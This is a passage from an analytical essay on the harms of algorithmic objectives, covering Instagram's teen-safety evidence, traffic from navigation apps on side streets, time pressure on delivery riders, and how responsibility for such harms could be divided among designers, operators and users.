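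Some harms are much rarer and much worse. In June 2019, Meta's staff examined which accounts Instagram was suggesting to adults they had classed as groomers. Teenagers held 26% of the suggested accounts. In an internal chat the next year, an employee attributed 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules to the "People You May Know" feature. The software was suggesting accounts like those people already followed, as it did for everybody. Meta's staff found the problem only because they looked at the recommendations one dangerous group received, and they could not have found it by surveying average satisfaction.

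Teachers and police officers testified about burdens on people other than the users. An assistant principal in Albuquerque described pupils checking social media throughout lessons and pulling the teacher's attention away from the rest of the class. Such testimony shows that a harm exists and how it comes about, but it can't show how large the harm is across a state.

### The estimate of 21%

The court's main estimate of scale came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert who testified for the state. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, the share was 21%. He put the share at 15% for sleeping less than eight hours, 20% for symptoms of anxiety, 26% for symptoms of depression and, among middle-school pupils, 40% for disordered eating.

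Ward used a 2023 state survey of pupils and the medical literature, and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. To illustrate the basic arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose that 500 of 1,000 children use social media heavily and 290 of them have a mental health concern, compared with 190 of the 500 who use it little. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 100 of the 480 cases (21%), or one in ten of all the children.

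This estimate assumes that social media caused the whole difference. But unhappy children may turn to their phones for comfort, and parental neglect may leave a child both depressed and constantly online. If these explained half the difference, social media would account for 50 cases, or about 10%. Statistical adjustment can correct for such factors only as far as the survey measured them, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the social media use or the depression came first. The same limits apply to the court's figure that pupils who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than others to have symptoms of depression.

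The 21% also covers all social media. The court cites a survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% TikTok, 50% Instagram and 20% Facebook. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of feed ranking from those of bullying in private messages or having a phone in the bedroom. It is a serious attempt at an answer the court needed, but it doesn't measure how many children a better objective would spare from harm.

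### Researchers who doubt the link

Meta called three experts of its own, who testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. Outside the courtroom, Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, argues that the link between time on social media and young people's mental health is "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) likewise calls the research behind the alarm over social media shaky and often contradictory.

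The two camps disagree partly because they express the same data differently. In the invented survey of 1,000 children, heavy use is associated with 21% of the cases, but knowing whether a child is a heavy user explains only about 4% of the variation in who has a problem. Both figures are correct, so a sceptic could quote the 4% and a campaigner the 21%. Even the 4% reflects some link, and the camps still disagree about how much of it would remain after adjustment and whether heavy use leads to problems or the reverse.

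Experiments should settle whether social media use causes harm, because they randomly assign who cuts back. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes several. In 2018, researchers asked undergraduates to limit three apps to ten minutes each a day for three weeks. The students became less lonely, and those who started with high depression scores became less depressed. A 2025 analysis that pooled 32 studies found that restricting social media produced a modest average gain in well-being, while other reviews found an effect near zero.

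Researchers at Carleton University in Canada ran the four newest of these experiments, with more than 870 young adults, and found no improvement in mental health. In the first three, they asked some participants to keep their three most-used social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks, and checked the phones' own records. Participants had been averaging nearly three hours a day on social media. Those given the limit cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes, and most went over the limit. The experiments are therefore quite convincing evidence that telling young adults to cut back doesn't help them, but they can't show what would happen if someone actually went from three hours to 30 minutes.

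*Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) covers 2,358 people aged 18 to 24 who used social media several times a day and reported depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Among those who had dropped to once a day or less a year later, 57% no longer had all four symptoms after two years, compared with 49% of those who carried on. That is a worthwhile difference for a vulnerable group, and an average over all users would hide it. But those who cut back chose to do so, and some may have done so because they were already feeling better.

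Trials that restrict one person at a time can also miss harm to a group, as the TikTok prices show. A student who gives up the app alone loses touch with friends who still use it. That loss could cancel whatever she gains in sleep and calm, and the trial would show no effect even if the whole group would be better off without the app.

A national ban should avoid this by removing everyone at once. Australia has required large platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that, in a study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months later. Because use has changed so little, researchers can't yet learn much from the ban about mental health. The British government has tried restrictions on a small scale, including a limit of 15 minutes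 a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes how 13- to 17-year-olds experienced them, which is useful for designing a rule but can't be used to estimate the size of an effect.

A trial in Bradford, England, may do better on both counts. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* announced that the trial would recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, starting in autumn 2026, and called it the first trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* described a planned limit of one hour a day, with no use between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. An app on the pupils' phones will enforce the limit, so the result won't depend on willpower. The researchers will randomise whole year groups so that classmates cut back together.

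The trial lasts six weeks, and its main outcome is anxiety across all 4,000 pupils. Forty of them will be in the heaviest-using 1%, and about twenty of those will be subject to the limit, so even this trial could miss a large benefit to the pupils who need it most.

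## Measuring who is harmed by routing software

Drivers affect one another just as the Bradford classmates do. If half the drivers in a city got a new routing rule, they would still share queues with the other half, so comparing the two halves would miss part of the effect. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, expect their results to understate the differences for this reason, although their drivers are simulated. Comparing the two halves would also leave out residents who aren't driving.

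Researchers have mostly used two other kinds of evidence, simulations and traffic counts. In a simulation, they can run the same morning's traffic with and without apps, but the result depends on what they assume about how people drive. Traffic counts record real cars, but they don't show which drivers are following an app.

### Side streets in simulations

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, modeled two kinds of driver. Drivers with an app take the quickest route, while drivers without one know little about the smaller roads and prefer big ones, which they consider safe and fast. Thai and colleagues applied the model to a map of Los Angeles and calculated the user equilibrium for both kinds of driver together, then repeated the calculation with more and more app users.

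Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes the main results. As app use grew, total distance driven fell because routes became more efficient. But each additional 10% of drivers using apps brought a large relative increase in traffic on small roads, and the share of drivers spending 10 to 20 minutes on those roads rose sharply.

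City Monitor reported that in Los Angeles more than 70% of drivers without apps spent under four minutes of each hour on local roads, while about 75% of drivers with apps spent more than that. These figures appear to come from the model rather than a survey of motorists. The direction of the result is also nearly an assumption, because the model's drivers without apps avoid small roads from the start. The estimated size of the effect is only as reliable as the guess about how strongly those drivers avoid them.

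Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes another simulation by Bayen's team at the University of California, Berkeley. The team modeled a freeway accident twice, once with no drivers using apps and once with 20% using them. In the run with apps, app users headed for the exits, where queues built up and slowed the freeway further. The side streets and their junctions also jammed. The simulation covered a single accident, and the article gives no total delay for either run. Bayen said nobody had yet worked out whether apps make traffic better or worse across a whole region.

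In these models, a shortcut stops saving time once a fairly small share of drivers use an app. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) gives an example where travel times on the freeway and the alternatives become equal when about 17% of drivers use one. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, modelled a trip in Los Angeles where one side road stopped being a shortcut at about 35%. Beyond that point, residents have the traffic and drivers no longer save time, as with the 500 cars in the two-road example.

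### What traffic counters recorded

Some of the best real traffic counts come from the I-210 freeway north-east of Los Angeles. Cabannes examined sensor data from two exits that Google Maps often suggested to drivers in 2017. Between 2013 and 2017, typical evening rush-hour flow rose to about one and a half times its earlier level at one exit and about three times at the other. From 2014 to 2015, journeys on the parallel local routes became about 20%, or roughly five minutes, longer. The freeway journey stayed at around 15 minutes, so drivers who remained on the freeway saw no visible benefit. Either new drivers had filled the space, or too few had left to make a difference.

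These figures fit the simulations well, but the sensors don't record where the cars came from or why they left the freeway. Cabannes thinks growth in local demand probably doesn't explain the whole increase, and he attributes part of it to apps. He doesn't say how much, because that would require records of complete journeys, which the app companies have but cities generally don't.

The same gap affects the other places with figures:

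| Place | Before, or on an ordinary day | After, or during a jam | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-210, busier of the two exits | 2013 level | about three times as much in 2017 | growth in local demand |
| Fort Lee Road, Leonia | 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 | 14,000 in 2017 | more traffic for the bridge |
| Hall Lane, Newtown, Connecticut | 125 to 150 vehicles a day | about 600 when the interstate is blocked | the blockage itself |
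| Minor roads in London | 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 | 10.4 billion in 2019 | more minicabs and deliveries |

Cabannes attributes the Leonia figures to the town's mayor. They compare one year with another, while the figures the mayor gave BTPM NPR compare ordinary and bad days at the bridge. The later count of 14,000 vehicles is high for a type of road designed for fewer than 6,300 a day. But drivers used the town as a shortcut long before the apps, so some of the 14,000 would have come anyway. Cabannes also mentions that a bus killed a pedestrian on Fort Lee Road in 2014, but that was the year of the lower count, so the death is poor evidence of harm from the later increase.

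It is easier to see how the harm happens on Hall Lane, which Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* describes as a "one-and-a-half" lane road where two small vehicles may not be able to pass each other. When the interstate was blocked, drivers arrived in cars, coaches and lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and had to wait for a tow truck. It seems unlikely that so many strangers would have found the lane with a paper map, although the police chief's figures don't show how many of the 600 were using apps.

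Some local figures are more doubtful. The NZ Herald reported an increase of 45,000 cars a day on "some residential streets" in Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta. On a single street, that would be 31 extra cars a minute, day and night. The number probably covers several streets, or fairly large roads with houses on them. A Brookhaven city councilman linked the increase to population growth and said the apps hadn't created the traffic but had shown drivers routes they wouldn't otherwise have known.

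Even where researchers have tracked whole journeys, they have identified shortcuts but not why drivers took them. Cabannes cites a study of Fremont, California, which found that 10% of the afternoon traffic that belonged on the freeway was using two local roads in 2019. In nearby Pleasanton, through traffic made up 84% of the vehicles on one street in 2016. But Pleasanton was already fighting this kind of traffic in 2000, before navigation apps. Silicon Valley also added 152,000 jobs but only 28,000 homes between 2014 and 2018, so many of the new workers had to commute through places like Fremont with or without the apps.

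The effects of the traffic matter more to residents than its cause. City Monitor cites British research which found that, per mile driven, pedestrians were 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones. A route through side streets that was as long as the main road would therefore add 17% to the expected number of these deaths and injuries. A route at least 15% shorter would offset the increase, assuming it carried the average risk for its type of road. Even if the total stayed the same, people on the side streets would bear more of the harm.

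### Towns that pay for the roads

Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened 3,052 news articles and found 90 separate stories of trouble that journalists attributed to navigation technology. Congestion appeared in 34 of them, heavy lorries in 21, damage to roads, vehicles or property in 11, accidents in 9 and pollution in 8. Some stories reported several problems. The collection is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because journalists don't report on streets without problems, the search was in English, and more than half of the stories came from Britain.

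Cabannes points out that American states maintain the highways, while towns generally have to maintain their local roads. Engineers design a local road in an American city for fewer than 700 vehicles a day. When a lorry leaves the highway to save its driver ten minutes, the state's road gets a little less wear and the town's road gets more, but the town gets no extra money for repairs. Cabannes argues that states should help pay for local roads that commuters use.

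AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* describes the problem in Trémuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway. The mayor said that apps sent cars and lorries through the centre as soon as the expressway slowed, and that he had seen this happen when the expressway wasn't really congested. The town had already paid for repairs and traffic calming. The mayor's account is evidence of a problem, but the article gives no vehicle counts from which to estimate its size.

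In Rungis, near Paris, part of the trouble came from errors in Waze's map rather than from the app's objective. The mayor contacted a volunteer who helps run Waze's map of France, and together they found that it misclassified the town's streets and did not account for a new bypass. Six months after they began working together, some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement, but others did not.

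### People breathing the exhaust

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from the GPS records of private cars and got routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers following a given service from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each case ten times with different drivers using the app.

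| In heavy traffic | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments used, if everyone follows an app | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of carbon dioxide emitted on highways and main arteries: no apps → everyone | 18% → 36% | 10% → 26% | 26% → 34% |
| App share with the lowest total emissions | 70–80% | 60–100%, depending on the service | 20–70%, depending on the service |

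In all three cities, apps reduced emissions at low levels of use. In Milan, some services gave their largest reduction, 19 to 22%, when every driver used them. In Rome the reductions ended at much lower levels of use, and at high levels Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9.1% compared with no app use. For most services, the environmental benefit disappeared when between 60 and 80% of drivers used them. TomTom's fuel-saving option followed the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when thousands of others take it too.

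The second row of the table seems to contradict the Los Angeles model, in which apps moved traffic from big roads to small ones. In the Italian cities, apps moved it from small roads to big ones. This is probably because the models treat drivers without apps differently. In the Los Angeles model, these drivers stick to the big roads. Cornacchia and colleagues have them look for the fastest route, but multiply each road's travel time by a random number between one and five to represent drivers' poor sense of how long each road takes. These drivers stray onto small roads, so giving them an app brings them back to the main ones. The results were similar with narrower and wider ranges of random numbers, but none of these versions gave drivers a preference for highways.

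Both kinds of driver probably exist. A commuter from out of town may know only the freeway, while a taxi driver knows many back routes. Apps would then bring out-of-town drivers onto side streets in Leonia and perhaps take some locals off side streets in Florence. Estimating the net effect would require measuring how people drive without navigation, which neither simulation did.

The Italian study also leaves out the days that cause most complaints. The researchers requested routes for future dates so that the services would assume typical traffic and not respond to accidents or roadworks. Hall Lane has no problem on a typical day. Because of this choice of dates, the results are better evidence about a normal rush hour than about a blocked interstate.

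If the Italian pattern holds elsewhere, the people most exposed to the added exhaust live beside main roads. In these simulations, nitrogen oxides, fine particles and noise rose and fell almost exactly with carbon dioxide. City Monitor cites Imperial College London research that found pollution near busy roads was two to three times the background level. But the simulations calculate exhaust emissions, not how much pollution people inhale, which also depends on wind, buildings and how many people live there.

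It's unclear how close real cities are to the 60 to 80% range. According to Route Fifty, a 2015 survey found that 90% of Americans with smartphones used maps for driving directions at least some of the time, but few would have been using one on any given trip. AlgorithmWatch reports that in 2022 Google Maps had 2.2 million daily users in France, Waze had 1.3 million and Apple's maps had 1.2 million. Even if nobody used more than one of them, that is about 7% of the population. The share among rush-hour drivers outside Paris could be far higher, but France as a whole was probably well below the level at which the simulated gains disappeared.

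### Time saved, and time lost to other drivers

Google has evidence that its users benefit. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that users save an average of 6.5% of their travel time, or about two minutes on a half-hour drive, and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. When the app found a route different from the driver's original one, the savings were 12.5% of travel time and 3.4% of emissions. The simulation used the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings once congestion returned. They may be right about a single user, but the Italian results suggest that they could be wrong about a city where nearly everyone has the app.

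The best evidence from real roads is Google's experiment in ten American cities. Arora and Kreidieh explain that the team chose roughly 100 frequently congested road segments in each city and made Google Maps steer drivers around them when another route took about as long. The team switched each city between the normal and altered versions on alternate days for six months. This avoids comparing drivers who share a road, because the same version affects everyone driving in a city on a given day, including people without the app.

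The altered version changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips observed. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, which would save about six seconds on a half-hour drive. No driver would notice that, but over 100,000 such drives it adds up to about 175 hours.

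The experiment is good evidence that giving each driver their own best route makes other drivers worse off, and that an operator can recover part of the loss with little effort. It doesn't show whether routing apps are better than no apps, because it compared two versions of Google Maps. It measured speed and fuel, so a street that took more cars without slowing down would count as a success even if its residents hated the noise. The team limited this risk by choosing alternative roads of a similar type.

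Cabannes describes two small imaginary road networks, one where every driver's trip gets shorter as more people use routing apps and one where every trip gets longer. No single percentage of drivers using apps can therefore mark where harm begins on all networks. The effect of the apps depends on the roads, the amount of traffic and what drivers would have done otherwise.

### Other objectives, other neighbourhoods

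A company that changes its objective from speed to something more pleasant may simply burden different people. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, generated about 5,000 random trips in each of four cities: San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. They compared the fastest routes with scenic ones, simple ones and, in the two American cities, ones that avoided high-crime areas. Their software ignored congestion, so the results show where each objective would send people, not how traffic would respond.

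Scenic routes moved cars from highways to parks, waterfronts and popular districts. Cars on these routes spent 25 to 50% more of their time on slow roads than cars on the other routes. On trips of about ten kilometres, scenic routes had four or five more turns than the fastest route. Simple routes moved cars onto highways, which have few junctions.

For the safe routes, the researchers blocked the 10% of areas with the most crime, except for fast roads passing through them. Waze had introduced a similar feature in Rio de Janeiro before the 2016 Olympics. When the researchers used real taxi trips in San Francisco, the areas that lost traffic had a median household income of about $59,000 and the areas that gained it about $77,000. In New York the pattern reversed, with $99,000 in the areas that lost traffic and $92,000 in those that gained it. Losing traffic can also harm an area if the drivers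 would have stopped at its shops.

The choice of test trips can change which neighbourhoods appear to be harmed. In San Francisco, scenic routing moved taxi trips towards richer areas but random trips towards poorer ones. An operator who tests a new objective on random trips could therefore misjudge which neighbourhoods it will harm. Johnson and colleagues also checked Google Maps and MapQuest and found no major side effects compared with the fastest route. This doesn't show that the two services avoid sending cars through places like Leonia, because the fastest route may go through them too.

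### Drivers sent somewhere dangerous

Sometimes the objective harms the user. During the Los Angeles wildfires of 2017, some apps detected empty roads and sent drivers along them towards the fire, according to Communications of the ACM. The roads were empty because people had fled or stayed away. An objective based on travel time ranks such roads highly unless someone adds a constraint for the fire.

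Baxter Street in Los Angeles, a less extreme case, climbs at a gradient of 32%, so steeply that drivers can't easily see oncoming cars. In early 2018, residents reported that apps were sending commuters over it to avoid a bottleneck, and that vehicles were spinning out into their gardens. In May, the city made two blocks one-way so that through traffic could no longer drive uphill. Cabannes, who describes the case, doesn't say how many crashes happened before and after the change.

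These incidents show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. To estimate the risk, a researcher would need the number of trips on which an app gave such directions and the number of crashes on the routes drivers would have taken instead. Apps may also prevent some accidents by keeping lost drivers from braking suddenly or turning round.

### Couriers working to a plan

Couriers differ from other drivers because they can lose money by refusing a route or arriving late. Parcel couriers often have some slack because they can usually choose the order of their stops and many customers get only a rough arrival time. A courier carrying hot food has much less slack. In the noodle-shop example, the software weighed a late meal against ten minutes of a rider's time, but it had no term for the chance that he would run a red light to make up those minutes.

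China's food delivery platforms became the best-known case in September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. A former station manager for Meituan, the largest platform, recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders said the suggested routes sometimes ran against traffic. The article also cited Shanghai police figures showing that, on average, one delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days in the first half of 2017.

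The mechanism is convincing. If riders meet a deadline by speeding, software that learns from their delivery times may tighten it further, as if the deadline had been reasonable. The Shanghai figure is weaker evidence because it doesn't account for how many riders there were or how far they rode, and it predates the tightest of those limits. Riders paid per delivery also have a reason to hurry without any deadline.

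Within days of the article, Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Ele.me's button made a rider's safety depend partly on whether the customer agreed to wait, while Meituan's extra minutes applied regardless of the customer. Meituan later said that it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025. Researchers could use rule changes like these to measure the effect of time pressure if the platforms released injuries per million deliveries, riders' speeds and riders' pay for the months before and after.

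## Dividing responsibility between designers, operators and users

Suppose a food courier runs a red light to meet a deadline and knocks down a pedestrian. The courier chose to run the light, and the customer had declined to wait five more minutes. But an engineer wrote the formula that set the deadline, a manager approved it, and the platform earned money on the meal. All of them contributed to the injury, and holding one responsible doesn't excuse the others.

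Responsibility can mean deserving blame, or owing somebody an explanation, a repair or a payment. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a person morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Even so, people who run or judge these systems can make much progress in dividing responsibility by asking who controls the objective, who knew or could have known of the harm, who gains, and who could most easily prevent the harm.

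### The four tests

The control test rests on the moral idea that people are responsible for what they could have done differently. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its version of this idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm when their own faulty action caused it. A manager who raises the weight on replies could have left it alone, but a reader whose feed then fills with quarrels had no say in the change. The courier controlled his bicycle but not the deadline, so he is responsible for running the red light, and much less so for riders all over the city being in a hurry.

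The knowledge test exists because it is unfair to blame people for a danger they had no means of discovering. It also covers what they could have known, because otherwise a company could avoid blame by not looking for dangers. At a trial over Instagram in Oakland, California, in August 2026, a lawyer for the states suing Meta asked about messages between employees who were preparing a presentation for Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to the messages, Meta's lawyers had advised restricting the data he would see to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was unaware of the exchange.

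It seems unfair for those who profit from an activity to leave its losses to others. Economists add an argument about incentives, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* illustrates with a chimney. There is a 1% chance that a spark will do $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $100, and a device that catches sparks costs $80. If the sparks land on the owner's roof, he will buy the device. If they land on his neighbour's roof and he doesn't have to pay for the damage, he won't buy it, although it would leave the two households $20 better off overall. A platform that earns money from each extra minute of viewing, and pays nothing for the sleep its users lose, has much the same incentive.

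*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) gives the classic argument for the least-cost test, which places the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The argument is about preventing future accidents, regardless of who deserves blame for past ones. If the victim can prevent a $10 loss for $2 and the other party can prevent it for $9, society saves $7 when the victim takes the precaution instead of the other party.

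Any division of responsibility also has to allow for people whom the threat of a lawsuit won't deter. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that someone thinking of uploading a fake sex video can prevent the harm at no cost, while a platform has to pay for staff or software to find the video. But if the uploader is anonymous, abroad or penniless, the threat won't stop him. Among those who would respond to it, the platform may be the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

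The tests often conflict. A commuter gains from a shortcut without knowing how it affects the street. A parent has no control over a feed but can take the phone out of the bedroom. The conflict is worst when the victim is the person who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If a resident could shut out traffic noise with $2,000 of double glazing, and rerouting the cars would cost $9,000, the least-cost test puts the burden on the resident, who neither caused the noise nor gained from it.

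Much of this conflict disappears if one person acts and another pays. The resident installs the glazing, and those who gain from the traffic pay for it. Paying for the precaution instead of the damage also avoids encouraging carelessness. The Berkman Klein essay describes a hypothetical farmer who lets his cattle wander near the railway because the railway has to pay for any that its trains hit. A resident who is paid for glazing but not for lost sleep has no reason to be careless. As a rule of thumb, then, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should act, and those who gain should pay. Those with control and knowledge have to explain what happened and, if somebody was at fault, take the blame.

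### Why responsibility gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility for harm when many people contributed to the software. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since updated her account. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions, and separate groups write separate parts of the software. The program also depends on other firms' programs and on hardware that may fail. If a navigation app sends a car down the wrong lane, the cause could be the weights the app gives to roads, a map that volunteers edit, late traffic data or the phone's estimate of its own position.

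Several teams can together cause harm even when every part of the system works. Suppose a video app blocks any launch that adds more than five minutes to teenagers' use after midnight, and five teams each launch a change that adds three. Every change passes, and together they add fifteen minutes, which nobody decided to do. Each team stayed within the limit, so the company needs somebody who is responsible for the total.

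People make responsibility harder to assign when they call a harm a "bug", as though software errors were unavoidable, or say that the algorithm did it. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part but intends nothing. Overdorf and colleagues cite a lawsuit accusing Facebook of overstating the time people spent watching videos by as much as 900%. They warn that companies may escape the consequences by calling such harms accidents of machine learning.

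When the people who set up a system are hard to identify, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also put up with trouble from a clogged pipe for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los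 Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. Likewise, a lorry driver who gets stuck in Hall Lane should perhaps have turned back sooner. But he will be fined and pictured in the local paper, and if his app treats a 50-foot trailer like a family car, the person who decided that will get no such publicity. Each person's fair share of the blame depends on what they could see and change at the time.

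### A shop and a navigation app

Suppose the garden shop from earlier rents a recommender and chooses "maximise revenue" from the vendor's menu. The software detects that customers who pay by instalments buy more expensive mowers, so it shows them ride-on models that many can't afford. The table applies the four tests to this shop and to a navigation app that sends commuters down residential streets.

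| | Shop with a rented recommender | Navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the objective? | The vendor writes the menu, and the shop picks from it | The app company. Drivers can set a few preferences |
| Who knew, or could have known? | The shop sees missed payments. The vendor may see the same pattern at other shops | The company has journey records, and the town can count cars. A commuter sees one trip |
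| Who gains? | The shop, and the vendor through its fees | The company, and drivers until the shortcut fills up |
| Who could prevent it most cheaply? | The shop, if the menu has a better option. Otherwise the vendor | An app with most of the traffic. Otherwise the road authority |
| Reasoned division | Mainly the shop, with the vendor responsible for the menu and its warnings | The company for its routes, the road authority for limits on all apps |
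| Fact that would change it | The vendor knew of the harm and kept quiet | The app guides only a small share of the cars |

If the menu contains a better objective, the shop should bear most of the responsibility, because it chose the current one, can see the missed payments and could change the setting in a minute. Suppose instead that the menu has nothing better, and each of the vendor's 1,000 customers would have to spend $2,000 on its own filter for unaffordable purchases, or $2 million in total. If the vendor could build one filter for all of them for $100,000, it should do so, and could recover the cost by charging each shop $100.

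Cooper and colleagues divide responsibility similarly. The maker of a component should state the limits of its proper use, and the buyer should check that it suits the job. If the vendor had seen customers get into debt at other shops and said nothing, it would deserve most of the blame.

The app company should answer for the routes it recommends because it sets the objective and has the records. A driver who obeys the signs bears little responsibility, since he can't see what hundreds of other drivers are doing. But an app used by too few of the drivers can't clear a side street of traffic on its own, as in the two-road example, and Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze could undo the harm that several such apps cause together. The road authority therefore shares the responsibility, because it can set one limit for everybody.

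The company can estimate its share of the traffic from its own records, so if it defends itself by saying that share is small, it should publish the figure.

A lack of complaints from residents is a poor defence. The Berkman Klein essay describes a factory whose pollution costs 100 households $10 each and could be prevented with a $750 filter. If all the households claimed, the factory would owe $1,000, so the filter would be cheaper. If only 60 can afford to claim, it owes $600 and keeps polluting. Residents who lose a few seconds each have even less reason to claim, so somebody has to add up their losses for them.

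### Consent and settings

Agreeing to a service means less when it is hard to refuse, which weakens a company's defence that users agreed and can change their settings. In the student survey, the average TikTok user wanted money to leave the app while others stayed, but would have paid for everybody to leave. Staying on the app is therefore weak evidence of approval.

In the economic model in *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), the right level of platform liability for harm to users depends on whether an interaction needs the user's consent, how far users take the harms into account, and whether others can observe the platform's efforts.

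The Oakland trial produced unusually clear figures on how many teenagers use Instagram's optional settings. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, internal documents put adoption at 1.8% for "Take a Break", which reminds people to pause after a fixed time, and 8.7% for "Quiet Mode", which silences late-night notifications. In December 2021 Mosseri had written that more than 90% of teenagers who set the break reminders kept them on. That may well have been true, but at 1.8% adoption it amounts to only about 1.6% of teenagers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) found that adoption of screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls at Meta and TikTok was often below 2% of minors.

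Mosseri replied that use had since improved significantly and that these were two of many features. Meta made Take a Break the default on teen accounts in late 2024. The trial ended in a settlement of up to $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

The way Meta offered the tools contributed to their low use, though teenagers may also not want them. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find and that leadership did not approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning on such features by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

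People do use some controls. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed before the experiment began. Some controls are easier to use than others. In *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish public fund Sitra, LinkedIn was the only platform that let people turn off personalisation either temporarily or permanently. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, has taken part in a complaint to the Irish regulator about how Meta offers its feed without profiling.

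When users keep a default setting, that doesn't establish that they want it, because many keep whatever setting they are given. A company that wanted to know could require every new user to choose between two equally prominent options and count the answers.

Even rarely used settings can be informative. KGI's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) calls them the most accurate evidence, on many platforms, of what users want in the long run, and suggests extrapolating from the users who state their preferences to those who don't. That is a sensible use of a small sample, but it would not be sensible to treat everyone else's silence as consent.

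People who don't use the software have no settings to change. The woman in the Leonia driveway can't ask Waze for fewer cars, and a teacher can't turn on Quiet Mode for sleepy students. Spier and Van Loo think the case for platform liability is strongest when harm falls on such "involuntary bystanders", because a platform has too little commercial reason to protect them.

### The case for leaving it to users and parents

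Unlike the company, parents know whether a teenager watching videos at midnight has school at eight or is on holiday. They can also move the charger to the kitchen for free. Meta gives them some help on Instagram by automatically putting teenagers into protective accounts and requiring a parent's permission before anyone under 16 can loosen the settings. A rule that limited viewing for every user would also restrict people who enjoy an evening of videos and don't regret it.

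Spier and Van Loo recount a similar economic argument by the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who say that customers avoid dangerous products and pay more for safe ones, so firms have good reason to make their products safe without the expense of lawsuits. A well-known study of many industries found no link between growth in product-liability suits and accident rates, although regulation may have been changing at the same time.

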